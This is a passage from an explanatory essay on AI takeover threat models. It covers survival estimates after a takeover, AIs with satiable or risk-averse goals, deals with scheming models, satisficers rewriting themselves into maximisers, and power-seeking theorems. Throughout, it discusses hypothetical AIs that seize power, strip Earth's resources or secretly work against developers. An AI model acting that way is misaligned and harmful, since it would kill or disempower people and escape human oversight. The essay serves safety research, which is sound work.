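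He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%. The possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly raises it a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, it kills about 30% of people.

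Greenblatt then adds deaths from the struggle for power and from AIs that actively want to harm people, which brings his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, so on average he expects about 50% of people to die.

The total depends heavily on the starting figure. The sceptical reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15%. If we replace 85% with the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, and change nothing else, the chance that AIs would care a little and that this would be enough is about 11%, and industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten.

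| Estimate | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, before revising | Takeover | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, as later revised | Takeover | 40% chance that over half of people die, 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt in Redwood Research's notes, 2025 | Takeover | About 50% of people die on average, 25% chance of extinction |
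| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | About 89% of people die on average |
| Levin, 2026 | None | 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in captivity, 8% that between 1% and 99% of people die, 63% that under 1% do |

The highest figures in the table come from *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a response to Greenblatt. Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin compares this all-or-nothing pattern with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill someone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

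Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many distant galaxies it would lose by sparing people. When current models defy people, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and a more powerful AI might be similarly irrational.

Levin does not show how the 89% follows from the unconditional figures, but they are consistent if takeovers account for all the cases in the 29% and 8% groups and no others. If everyone dies in the first group and about half of people die in the second, average deaths would be (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. On that reading, the estimate includes no takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which is the outcome that slight concern for humans is supposed to make possible. Levin's argument about resistance gives some reason to think such takeovers would be rare, but it is weaker for an AI strong enough to disarm people before they know they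 are in danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than Greenblatt, though Soares wrote in 2023 that he had not really tried to quantify his confidence and was not sure he would go above 90%. Both Greenblatt and Levin say their disagreement should make little difference to what people do about AI.

### How the survivors would live

Survival estimates do not measure how many people would have room to live well. Greenblatt counts people in shelters as alive, while Levin puts a small captive population in the same category as extinction.

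*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people whom an AI chose to spare would probably live very well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, and treating them badly makes it cheaper to get. A superintelligence would want nothing from people, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them. Even a slight concern for human welfare would be enough for it to treat them well. Most people would similarly be reluctant to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out or suffer if they could easily prevent it.

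The argument depends on what the AI values. If it cares about people's welfare and wishes, people live comfortably but without power. If it wants only to keep the species from dying out, a shelter is enough, and people end up confined. The essay's author accepts in the comments that an even stingier AI might let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

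One commenter thought that people would live comfortably without power only if the AI's concern for them fell in a narrow range. If it valued them slightly less, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it would share power with them. The range is probably wider than that, at least for an AI that gives people a share of resources equal to the weight they have in its values. That weight could be anywhere from a billionth to a thousandth without either result. Another commenter pointed to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and species that are now extinct, and asked why an AI that learned from human data would do better. Others replied that people do devote some effort to protecting endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be ample for humans. But people protect species mostly by preserving a population and its habitat, without considering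 what each animal wants.

An AI could also get people's consent in a way that makes it hard to say whether they survived. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that let people choose between death, a basic life in a shelter and a thousand-times-richer life as an upload. Most might choose to become uploads, but only because the AI had taken away their previous life. Greenblatt's definition would count contented uploads as survivors, but the commenter thought that many people, given their present beliefs, would consider the change closer to death.

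None of the arguments that an AI would care slightly about people implies that they would both flourish and control their own future. If an AI gave people a billionth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, they would have 20 galaxies. That would be more than enough room for everyone now alive to live well, but the AI would still decide what happened in the rest and whether people could keep their share.

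## Goals that can be satisfied

An AI that values every star equally loses billions of things it wants if it delays by a month to spare people. An AI with a goal that can be satisfied would have almost everything it wanted long before it ran out of stars, so after a takeover, much less concern for people would be enough for it to spare them. Before a takeover, people might be able to offer the AI something it preferred to attempting one.

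### Caps, ceilings and deadlines

Some goals have a cap that an AI can reach. An AI that wants 60 units of resource and has no use for a 61st has a goal of this kind. Other goals approach a ceiling without reaching it. Suppose *m* units are worth

1 − 2^(−*m*)

The first unit gives the AI half the maximum value of 1, and each further unit halves the remaining gap. Three units are worth 0.875 and ten about 0.999. The AI always prefers more, but after a few dozen units the gain from another is tiny.

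A goal with a ceiling on its value can still be insatiable in practice if the ceiling is too far away. If *m* units are worth 1 − 2^(−*m*/1000), their value cannot exceed 1, but 100 units are worth less than 0.07. The hundredth unit is worth 93% as much as the first, so in a world of 100 units the AI behaves almost exactly like one with an insatiable goal. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an AI whose goal levelled off only after a trillion galaxies would be resource-hungry in practice.

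A goal can also be limited in time or place. An AI that has to make 100 paperclips by this evening has no use for another galaxy, because nothing it built there would help in time. A limit on place is weaker, because it restricts where results count but not where the AI gets its resources. An AI that cares only about the temperature of one building might still want every power station on the planet to heat and defend the building.

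Neither limit makes the AI care about what it leaves behind. An AI running a factory could meet an evening deadline by draining the town's reservoir, and its score would not drop if the townspeople had no water the next morning.

### How much concern is enough

In the 100-unit world, an AI whose goal is fully met at 60 units has no reason either to take people's one unit or to leave it. If it gives people any positive weight, however small, it will leave them the unit.

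The AI that values *m* units at 1 − 2^(−*m*) still takes the last unit if nothing else counts, but it gains only

(1 − 2^(−100)) − (1 − 2^(−99)) = 2^(−100)

which is about 8 × 10^(−31). Suppose its objective also includes an amount *ε* that it receives if people keep their unit. It then spares them whenever *ε* is larger than 8 × 10^(−31). For an AI whose score is the number of units it holds, *ε* would have to be larger than 1.

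Part of that difference arises because one score runs up to 100 and the other only up to 1. The table scales every goal so that 100 units are worth 1, or within 1% of it.

| Value of *m* units | Concern needed to save people (*ε* must be larger than this) |
|---|---|
| *m*/100 | 0.01 |
| √*m*/10 | 0.005 |
| *m*/(*m* + 1) | 0.0001 |
| 1 − 2^(−*m*) | 8 × 10^(−31) |
| *m*/60, with a cap at 1 | 0 |

People need less concern from an AI whose goal can be satisfied, but they still need some. If the AI gave them a weight of one trillionth, they would keep their unit in the last two rows but lose it in the first three. With no weight, they lose it in every row except the last, where the outcome depends on chance or convenience.

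### One preference that never fills up

An AI would probably have many preferences, and in *If Anyone Builds It* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single insatiable one makes the whole set insatiable. An AI might achieve nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for its one remaining goal. The messier its preferences, the more likely it is to have such a goal. If it has 1,000 independent preferences and each has a 1% chance of being insatiable, at least one almost certainly is. Christiano's argument for kindness uses the same reasoning to support the opposite conclusion.

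Suppose an AI gives 99.9% of its weight to a goal with a ceiling and 0.1% to a goal without one:

0.999 × (1 − 2^(−*m*)) + 0.001 × *m*/100

Taking people's unit now gains the AI 0.00001, almost all of it from the second part of its objective. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AI is then resource-hungry again, and a trillionth of concern for people is no longer enough to save them. But the gain would be a thousand times larger if the whole objective were linear, so people need only a thousandth of the concern they would need in that case.

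This could make a large difference at the scale of the real universe. Suppose an AI gives up a billionth of all resources by sparing humanity, and puts only a thousandth of its weight on an insatiable goal. It then loses a trillionth of its total value. Suppose it also puts a thousandth of its weight on existing people living well. Fully satisfying that preference would be worth a billion times more than the loss.

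This calculation scores each preference by how close it comes to its maximum possible satisfaction. If an AI instead assigned one fixed value to each star and another to each person, enough stars would outweigh everyone alive. Nobody knows which of these scales, if either, training would produce.

### Doubt, and the wish to guard what it has

An AI with a modest goal could still use unlimited resources if it were never certain that it had achieved the goal. Bostrom raised this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to one of the book's chapters, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it would always rather become more certain that there are really ten than stop. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's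 expense.

Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 if there are not. The AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that it miscounted, and building a computer the size of a planet would reduce that to one in a billion. The computer would raise the expected value from 0.999999 to 0.999999999, a gain of just under a millionth. If building it would kill everyone, an AI indifferent to people would still build it, but an AI that gave human survival a weight of one hundred-thousandth would not, because the loss would be about ten times the gain.

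Doubt therefore turns a goal with a cap into a goal with a ceiling. How much the AI must care about people to leave them resources then depends on how quickly more resources reduce its doubt. If each unit halves the doubt, the hundredth unit is worth 8 × 10^(−31), as before. If the doubt after *m* units is 1/*m*, the hundredth unit is worth about 0.0001, and the AI must care about people far more.

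Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could use extra resources to guard its results as well as to check them. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red could spend more energy making sure the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might gather matter from across the universe in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later. Such a goal is harder to satisfy than wanting to be sure of a count, because it is always possible to imagine a stronger attacker.

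Some goals would give the AI a reason to stop checking its work. If it must make ten paperclips today, further checks are useless after today because it can no longer correct a mistake. A goal of making ten paperclips as soon as possible has no such end point.

If an AI had a new target every year, turning the planet into computers could also jeopardize next year's production by provoking human resistance or causing an accident. After thousands of recounts, either might be more likely than a remaining error in the count. This argument is weaker for an AI that has already taken over, since human resistance would pose little threat to it.

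### Ruin on the way to a modest goal

An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied might still destroy humanity while pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and that the most straightforward way to reach the others would be to extract Earth's resources until nobody could live there. It could achieve its goal without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not bother to spare them. It might also see people as competitors for the solar systems it wanted.

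In the 100-unit world, suppose the AI needs 60 units and people's unit is the closest. The AI can take that unit or a more distant one, and it ends up with 60 either way. If the more distant unit takes a month longer to collect, and the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that something will stop it during that month, sparing people reduces the value it can expect from its goal by a millionth.

An AI that wanted only a few nearby solar systems would lose nothing to the expansion of space, because the stars of the Milky Way will not drift out of reach. But the risk in this example is about 66,000 times the share of galaxies that a resource-hungry AI would lose to expansion in a month. So even a patient AI with a modest goal might hurry if its hold on power were not yet secure.

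### Bostrom's case for values that need only a small share

Bostrom has also used satiable values to argue for a more hopeful possibility. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that very great wealth could ease conflicts between values. Many values have diminishing returns, so a rich enough society could satisfy them almost completely with a small part of what it had. By their figures, if the world economy doubled about six times, to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone an income of $40,000 a year.

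Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only a little about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, the planner eventually discourages factory farming. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never do so, but with enough wealth it might not matter how much the planner cared, provided it was "at least a tiny little bit". They conclude that in a world of such abundance, it would be more important to avoid having no altruism at all than to have a high average level of it. They call this minimum generosity epsilon-magnanimity.

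The example depends on the planner's main value having diminishing returns. Suppose that ending factory farming uses up one unit of an economy of *G* units. If the planner values output logarithmically, the loss is

ln *G* − ln(*G* − 1) ≈ 1/*G*

so a planner who gives animals a weight of one millionth acts once the economy passes about a million units. If the planner values every unit of output equally, the loss is always 1, and no amount of growth makes that weight sufficient. The same difference separates a satiable AI that cares slightly about people from a resource-hungry one.

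Bostrom and colleagues were mainly advising humans on how to govern. They suggest that a future could be generous in this way if many actors with different values each had some influence, or if a single extremely powerful actor were itself slightly generous. Such an actor might be unsure which moral claims are true and choose to honour those it could satisfy with a trivial amount of resources.

The argument applies only to values that meet no direct opposition and compete with stronger values only for resources. Human survival meets this condition if the AI merely has other uses for the Earth, but not if the AI considers people a threat or has its own ideas about how they should live.

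### A sure share or a gamble for everything

People still have something to bargain with before a takeover, because the AI might fail. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning everything and gets nothing if it loses, and people offer it a guaranteed millionth of everything if it does not try. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would refuse that offer, and any other guaranteed share below 30%.

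Now suppose that a share *x* of everything is worth

*u*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 10^(−9))

The AI values a guaranteed millionth of the resources at 0.999. It values winning everything at almost exactly 1, so a 30% chance of winning everything is worth 0.3 to it. It accepts the offer, and would have accepted a guaranteed share of less than half a billionth.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest share a linear AI accepts | Smallest share this AI accepts |
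|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 billionths |
| 99% | 99% | 99 billionths |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | One millionth |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 0.1% |

Bargains with a linear AI are possible but leave people much less. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let people trade with partly misaligned AIs, imagines an AI that gives itself a 20% chance of taking over and offers to take 20% and leave the developers 80%. If the developers reveal defences that reduce its real chance to about 5%, its share shrinks to match. In another case, an AI that is 99.9% sure of winning asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves people the rest, which on Ord's figures would still be about 20 million galaxies.

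A linear AI gets no more on average from these splits than from fighting, unless a fight would destroy some of what both sides want. The last split also depends on an almost unbeatable AI keeping its word forever, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect.

### Training AIs to prefer a modest payment

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to have diminishing returns from resources, whatever else the AIs turn out to want. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility function they recommend, which they use with *α* = 0.01 as their main example, is

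*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is the earlier curve with a ceiling in different units, since each $69 halves the distance to the ceiling. Economists call it constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent is just as cautious about a given gamble however rich it is.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It cooperates in return for a payment *x* if

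0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which is true when *x* is more than 100 ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as $394, equivalent to about ten cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. A linear AI in the same position would demand at least 98% of the universe.

If *q* is the chance of payment and *p* is the chance that a takeover succeeds, the payment must be more than

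(1/*α*) × ln(*q* / (*q* − *p*))

With a 90% chance of payment instead of 51%, the sum drops to $81. But if the AI thinks payment is no more likely than a successful takeover, no sum is enough, even the whole universe. The deal depends much more on whether the AI believes the offer than on its size.

A developer could make an AI too risk-averse. An AI with a much higher *α* would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. One with an *α* 10,000 times lower than 0.01 would be almost neutral towards risks of around $1,000, but people could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more than that, so the training does not have to be precise.

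Their scheme would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning. They hope that less powerful AIs, which have more reason to cooperate, would admit to any unintended goals and help people make later systems safe. The scheme therefore works mainly by preventing takeovers and does little for people after a takeover.

Combining this kind of risk aversion with concern for people could even be dangerous. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was extremely averse to bad outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers to limit any concern for welfare with rules, laws and instructions. Combining slight concern with a satiable goal makes people safer only if the concern doesn't lead the AI to conclusions like this one.

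AIs might also reason their way out of preferences that look foolish, such as choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that these preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit them to cause the AI a sure loss. Many risk-averse agents that reject a gamble once would accept it if they expected to face it often enough for luck to even out, but a CARA agent that rejects it once also rejects any number of independent repetitions.

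A commenter on the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that developers who knew how to make a superintelligence cautious about resources would also know how to give it good goals. The commenter found it odd that they could make it want paperclips cautiously but couldn't stop it from wanting paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill reply that caution about resources is a much broader target, since many different final goals are compatible with it. It is also easier to reward correctly, because a trainer can calculate which of two gambles a cautious agent should choose but may not be able to tell whether an AI followed instructions properly across millions of lines of code.

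### Cheap preferences and believable offers

Developers might be able to satisfy some of an AI's unintended preferences without any special training. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that wants a high score from whatever system grades its work. Developers could give it that score as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The post compares the AI's desire to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can lead people to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

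If developers give such an AI 99% of what it could get, and it is 90% confident that they will continue, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 89%. This assumes that all its unintended preferences can be satisfied with few resources. If 10% of its motivation were a wish for long-term power, satisfying the other 90% could leave it free to concentrate on pursuing power, although it would still fear losing what developers give it if anyone caught it. A single insatiable preference is again the problem, but at this stage developers can still do something about it.

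Developers would also have to find out what an AI wanted. The post reports two trials of a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since superseded. The model was offered a charitable donation or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations cannot show whether that was true or whether the model thought the developers would disapprove of such preferences.

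An AI has good reasons to doubt any offer. Its developers control almost everything it sees, and some developers and users will make fake offers to test it. It may also expect society to change so much that nobody honours old promises. Small payments help because people can afford to make them many times and build up a long record of doing so, which would be impossible with a payment as large as half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and a communication channel that developers never use for false offers.

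Legal scholar Peter Salib would go further and let AIs own property and make contracts, as corporations can, whether or not they are conscious, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* He argues that if the law treats AIs as property, those that want resources cannot negotiate for them and have to seize power. Such rights could make promises of payment more believable, but they would also let an AI with an insatiable goal accumulate wealth openly.

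Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on the period when deals would be most useful. It describes a hypothetical company in 2028 that has automated software engineering and doesn't know whether its current model is secretly working against it. A deal with that model might help prevent a takeover by a more dangerous successor.

### Whether language models stop at a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue limited goals without overshooting. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks in which more was not always better. Some tasks involved homeostasis, or keeping a level near a target, as the body does with its temperature. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task and had access to the full history of its actions and rewards.

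With one level to control, both models mostly succeeded. At each step they could add to the level, which also rose or fell at random. They earned one point per unit added, but whenever the level was more than ten units from the target, they lost ten points for each unit of distance.

With two independent levels, both models sometimes pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps but finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it added larger and larger amounts and finished 10,978 units above the target. At step 99 of that run, it earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 because the level was too high, so it was not exploiting a loophole in the rewards.

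Another task had no target, but each added unit earned less as its total grew. At each step, a model divided up to ten units between two running totals, with a penalty if the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 onwards, and ended with 1,076 units in the first and 154 in the second. At the last step, adding those ten units to the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much, even ignoring the penalty. A hint about balance in the instructions reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

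The experiment shows that a limit stated in the instructions, with a penalty for exceeding it, did not reliably keep these models within it. It does not show that the models wanted more without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs as illustrations and do not report how often each failure occurred, and in some other runs the models succeeded throughout. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model may copy the pattern of its own earlier answers. Both models were small and are now far less capable than the leading ones.

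More recent models show some risk aversion, but much less than they would need to accept deals that offer them little. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the risk premium, the proportion of a gamble's expected value that a model will give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% when the expected value was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

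A model with a 15% risk premium would trade an even chance of $20 million for a guaranteed payment of about $8.5 million. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would make the same trade for $69. If the premium stayed at 15%, an AI with an even chance of taking over would give up that chance only for a guaranteed share of more than 40% of the universe. The premium might keep rising at higher stakes, but the results don't show that it would.

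Training can make models more cautious. For *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an agent with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained another copy, which could not see it, to respond in the same way. The training used 960 open-ended situations and excluded the format of the main test, which was a choice between gambles with stated probabilities.

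Dhoot and colleagues tried this on two Qwen models and two Gemma models. On the main test, both Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as the copies that could see the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The researchers then changed the format, for example by making the choice part of a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models picked the suitably cautious option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for versions trained directly on the test's format. For the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

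The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in gambles where the intended agent would be nearly indifferent. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and impatience makes sparing people a larger sacrifice for an AI that does take over.

The choices in these tests were also hypothetical and offered no power over anyone. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found that caution learned at low stakes carried over only partly to astronomically high ones. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so developers would have to rely on the AI's caution carrying over from training to a real opportunity.

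## Decision rules that settle for good enough

An AI whose goal is fully met by 60 units of resources is still a maximiser. Developers might instead keep the goal unchanged and change how the AI chooses, so that it accepts a good enough plan and stops looking for a better one.

### Satisficing and its two formal versions

The economist Herbert Simon proposed this way of choosing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He saw no evidence that people facing complicated decisions carry out the calculations that expected utility theory requires. In one of his examples, someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and each must be answered before the next arrives, so the seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000.

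Settling for good enough can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for a move that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a research survey, describes a satisficer as an agent that searches for an option that meets a set level and does not optimise. This definition leaves open why the agent stops searching. Someone who stops because more searching would take too much effort is still maximising, if the effort is counted as a loss. In *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), a debate about ethics, Philip Pettit argued that satisficing is irrational without some special reason, such as saving effort. Michael Slote took the more radical view that a person can rationally choose a worse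 option even when the better one takes no extra effort. The distinction matters for AI because an agent that stops only to save effort will search further as its computing power grows.

Writers on AI usually apply the threshold to expected utility. A satisficer in this sense accepts any option *a* for which

EU(*a*) ≥ *t*

This rule is easy to confuse with maximising a capped utility. Suppose an AI makes *n* paperclips and the target is 9. An AI using the threshold rule checks whether the expected value of *n* is at least 9. An AI with capped utility counts every outcome above 9 as 9 and maximises the expected value of the capped number.

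| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected capped utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Twenty for certain | 20 | 9 |
| Ten with probability 90%, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10^(101) with probability 10^(−100), otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10^(−100) |

The threshold rule accepts all four plans. The AI with capped utility accepts only the two certain ones and rates the last plan as almost worthless. Simon's original procedure also rejects both gambles, because it requires every possible outcome of a plan to be satisfactory. The last plan comes from the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong.

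The threshold rule's one advantage over a cap is that it gives the AI no reason to keep checking its results. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But the same tolerance for failure also lets it accept a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would find becoming a maximiser an easy way to reach its threshold. His argument has three steps:

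1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if the agent is a maximiser, unless other agents penalise it for being one.
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, a maximiser in its place would reach the threshold too.
3. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer's easier course is to become a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self.

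He concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find an exceptionally good way to forbid this.

Several readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. If it needs 9 paperclips and expects 12, becoming a maximiser might raise the expected number to 15, but 12 is already acceptable. Armstrong's argument shows only that the change would also be acceptable, not that the AI has a reason to make it.

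A commenter gave a case in which the satisficer does have a reason. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10.

Sally knows that, as a satisficer, she would accept the 9. Her expected winnings are therefore

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

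which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so its expected winnings are

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

which is just enough. Before the show starts, Sally's only acceptable option is to turn herself into a maximiser.

The example works only if Sally's threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If she needed 8.5 or less, she could stay as she was. If she needed 9.5, she would refuse the 9 anyway, so rewriting herself would gain her nothing. She would also have no reason to change if she were maximising a utility capped at 9, since the prizes of 9 and 10 would be worth the same to her.

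Another reply is that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance. She would then plan to refuse the first prize and keep to the plan without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepted this, but thought it meant that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. If it could not be sure of working out every strategy beforehand, it might still rewrite itself as a precaution. A commenter pointed out that the satisficer would still differ from a maximiser, because it can choose in its own way when several strategies are good enough.

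Developers might try to prevent such changes by requiring the AI to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on. In the comments, Armstrong objected that the AI would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its estimate.

### Why ties matter

Armstrong later decided that the main problem with satisficing was that it leaves an AI's behaviour undefined. Suppose an AI needs one paperclip and can make it by pressing a button. It could press the button and do nothing else, or it could turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, as long as the new agent pressed the button first. Both options meet the threshold, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

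A satisficer treats every option above its threshold as equally acceptable, so its choice depends on how it searches and which acceptable plan it finds first. A maximiser seldom has this problem, because exact ties for the best option are rare. A satisficing AI might be quite safe if it considered ordinary human plans first, but it might not be if it considered plans in random order.

Suppose a satisficer in the 100-unit world needs 60 units and picks them at random. It has a 60% chance of taking people's single unit.

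A commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that building a maximiser to gather resources is often a simple and effective way for a satisficer to meet a modest target. The maximiser would keep gathering them after the target was met. Another commenter noted that the new machine need not be a maximiser, since one that made paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough.

A satisficer might also avoid such plans for practical reasons. Trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could fail, whereas people might readily agree to a modest request. This reason for restraint lasts only while people can resist.

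Armstrong therefore distinguishes an unoptimised AI from an anti-optimised one. An unoptimised AI has little incentive to transform the universe, but it loses nothing by doing so. An anti-optimised AI would have to score worse for transforming the universe than for reaching its target without doing so. The score would have to cover every route to a transformed universe, including through helpers whose goals are unrelated to the AI's own. An ordinary satisficer is much easier to design because nobody has to specify any of this.

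### A tendency to keep options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reached a similar conclusion about satisficers with a different argument. Their satisficer picks with equal probability among the options whose expected utility is at least *t*.

One example is based on the video game Pac-Man. A ghost can eat the player at once, or the player can survive and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. The utilities can be assigned in six ways, and being eaten has each utility in two of them.

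| Utility of being eaten | Chance that a maximiser survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer's choices are less extreme than the maximiser's, but on average it survives just as often. A player who ignored the utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive as often. Survival is more common than death because it leads to two outcomes and death leads to only one. If survival led to 99 outcomes and death still led to one, all three players would survive 99% of the time on average.

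Turner and Tadepalli prove a general theorem with two main conditions. The agent's choice must depend only on the expected utilities of its options. The larger set of outcomes must also contain *n* copies of the smaller one, which means roughly that there are *n* ways to swap the smaller set with part of the larger without changing the options as a whole. Under these conditions, whatever utilities the agent gives the outcomes, at least *n* times as many ways of reassigning those utilities make it favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, where *n* is 2, two of the six assignments make the satisficer favour survival, none makes it favour death, and the other four are ties.

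Power usually lets an agent bring about more outcomes, so the theorem suggests that most goals would lead a satisficer to gain or keep power. But it counts all the reassigned goals equally, and developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results would not be worrying if the AI shared human interests, and would not apply if changing its goal could not redirect its choices in the required way. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on existential risk from AI. Staying alive in a video game is very different from taking over the world, and the theorem does not show how much power an agent would seek or what it would do to people to get it.

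The theorem also depends on how the satisficer breaks ties. If it prefers the plan that takes least effort, or the one most like what a person would do, its choice depends on more than expected utility and the theorem no longer applies. Picking an outcome at random is also very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to randomly turning the steering wheel. An AI that acted at random would rarely gain much power or achieve anything else.

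### Designs that try to stay non-maximising

In 2017 Armstrong proposed a doubly bounded satisficer, which rejects a plan if its expected utility is too low or too high. A commenter on his 2011 essay had already suggested a similar rule, in which a plan scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An AI following that rule would overshoot the range if it turned itself into a paperclip maximiser, so it has a reason not to.

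The upper limit excludes some dangerous plans but allows others. The gamble on 10^(101) paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is within the limits. The AI could also build a helper that maximised staples, provided the helper left about ten paperclips alone.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed a fuller design in a project called SatisfIA, which began publishing in 2024. Instead of a function to maximise, their agents have aspirations, which are constraints on what should happen. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest case, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. An ordinary satisficer only has to reach the target, so it could still maximise.

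One example is a household robot that buys apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three or six apples. Suppose its target is an expected 2.5 apples.

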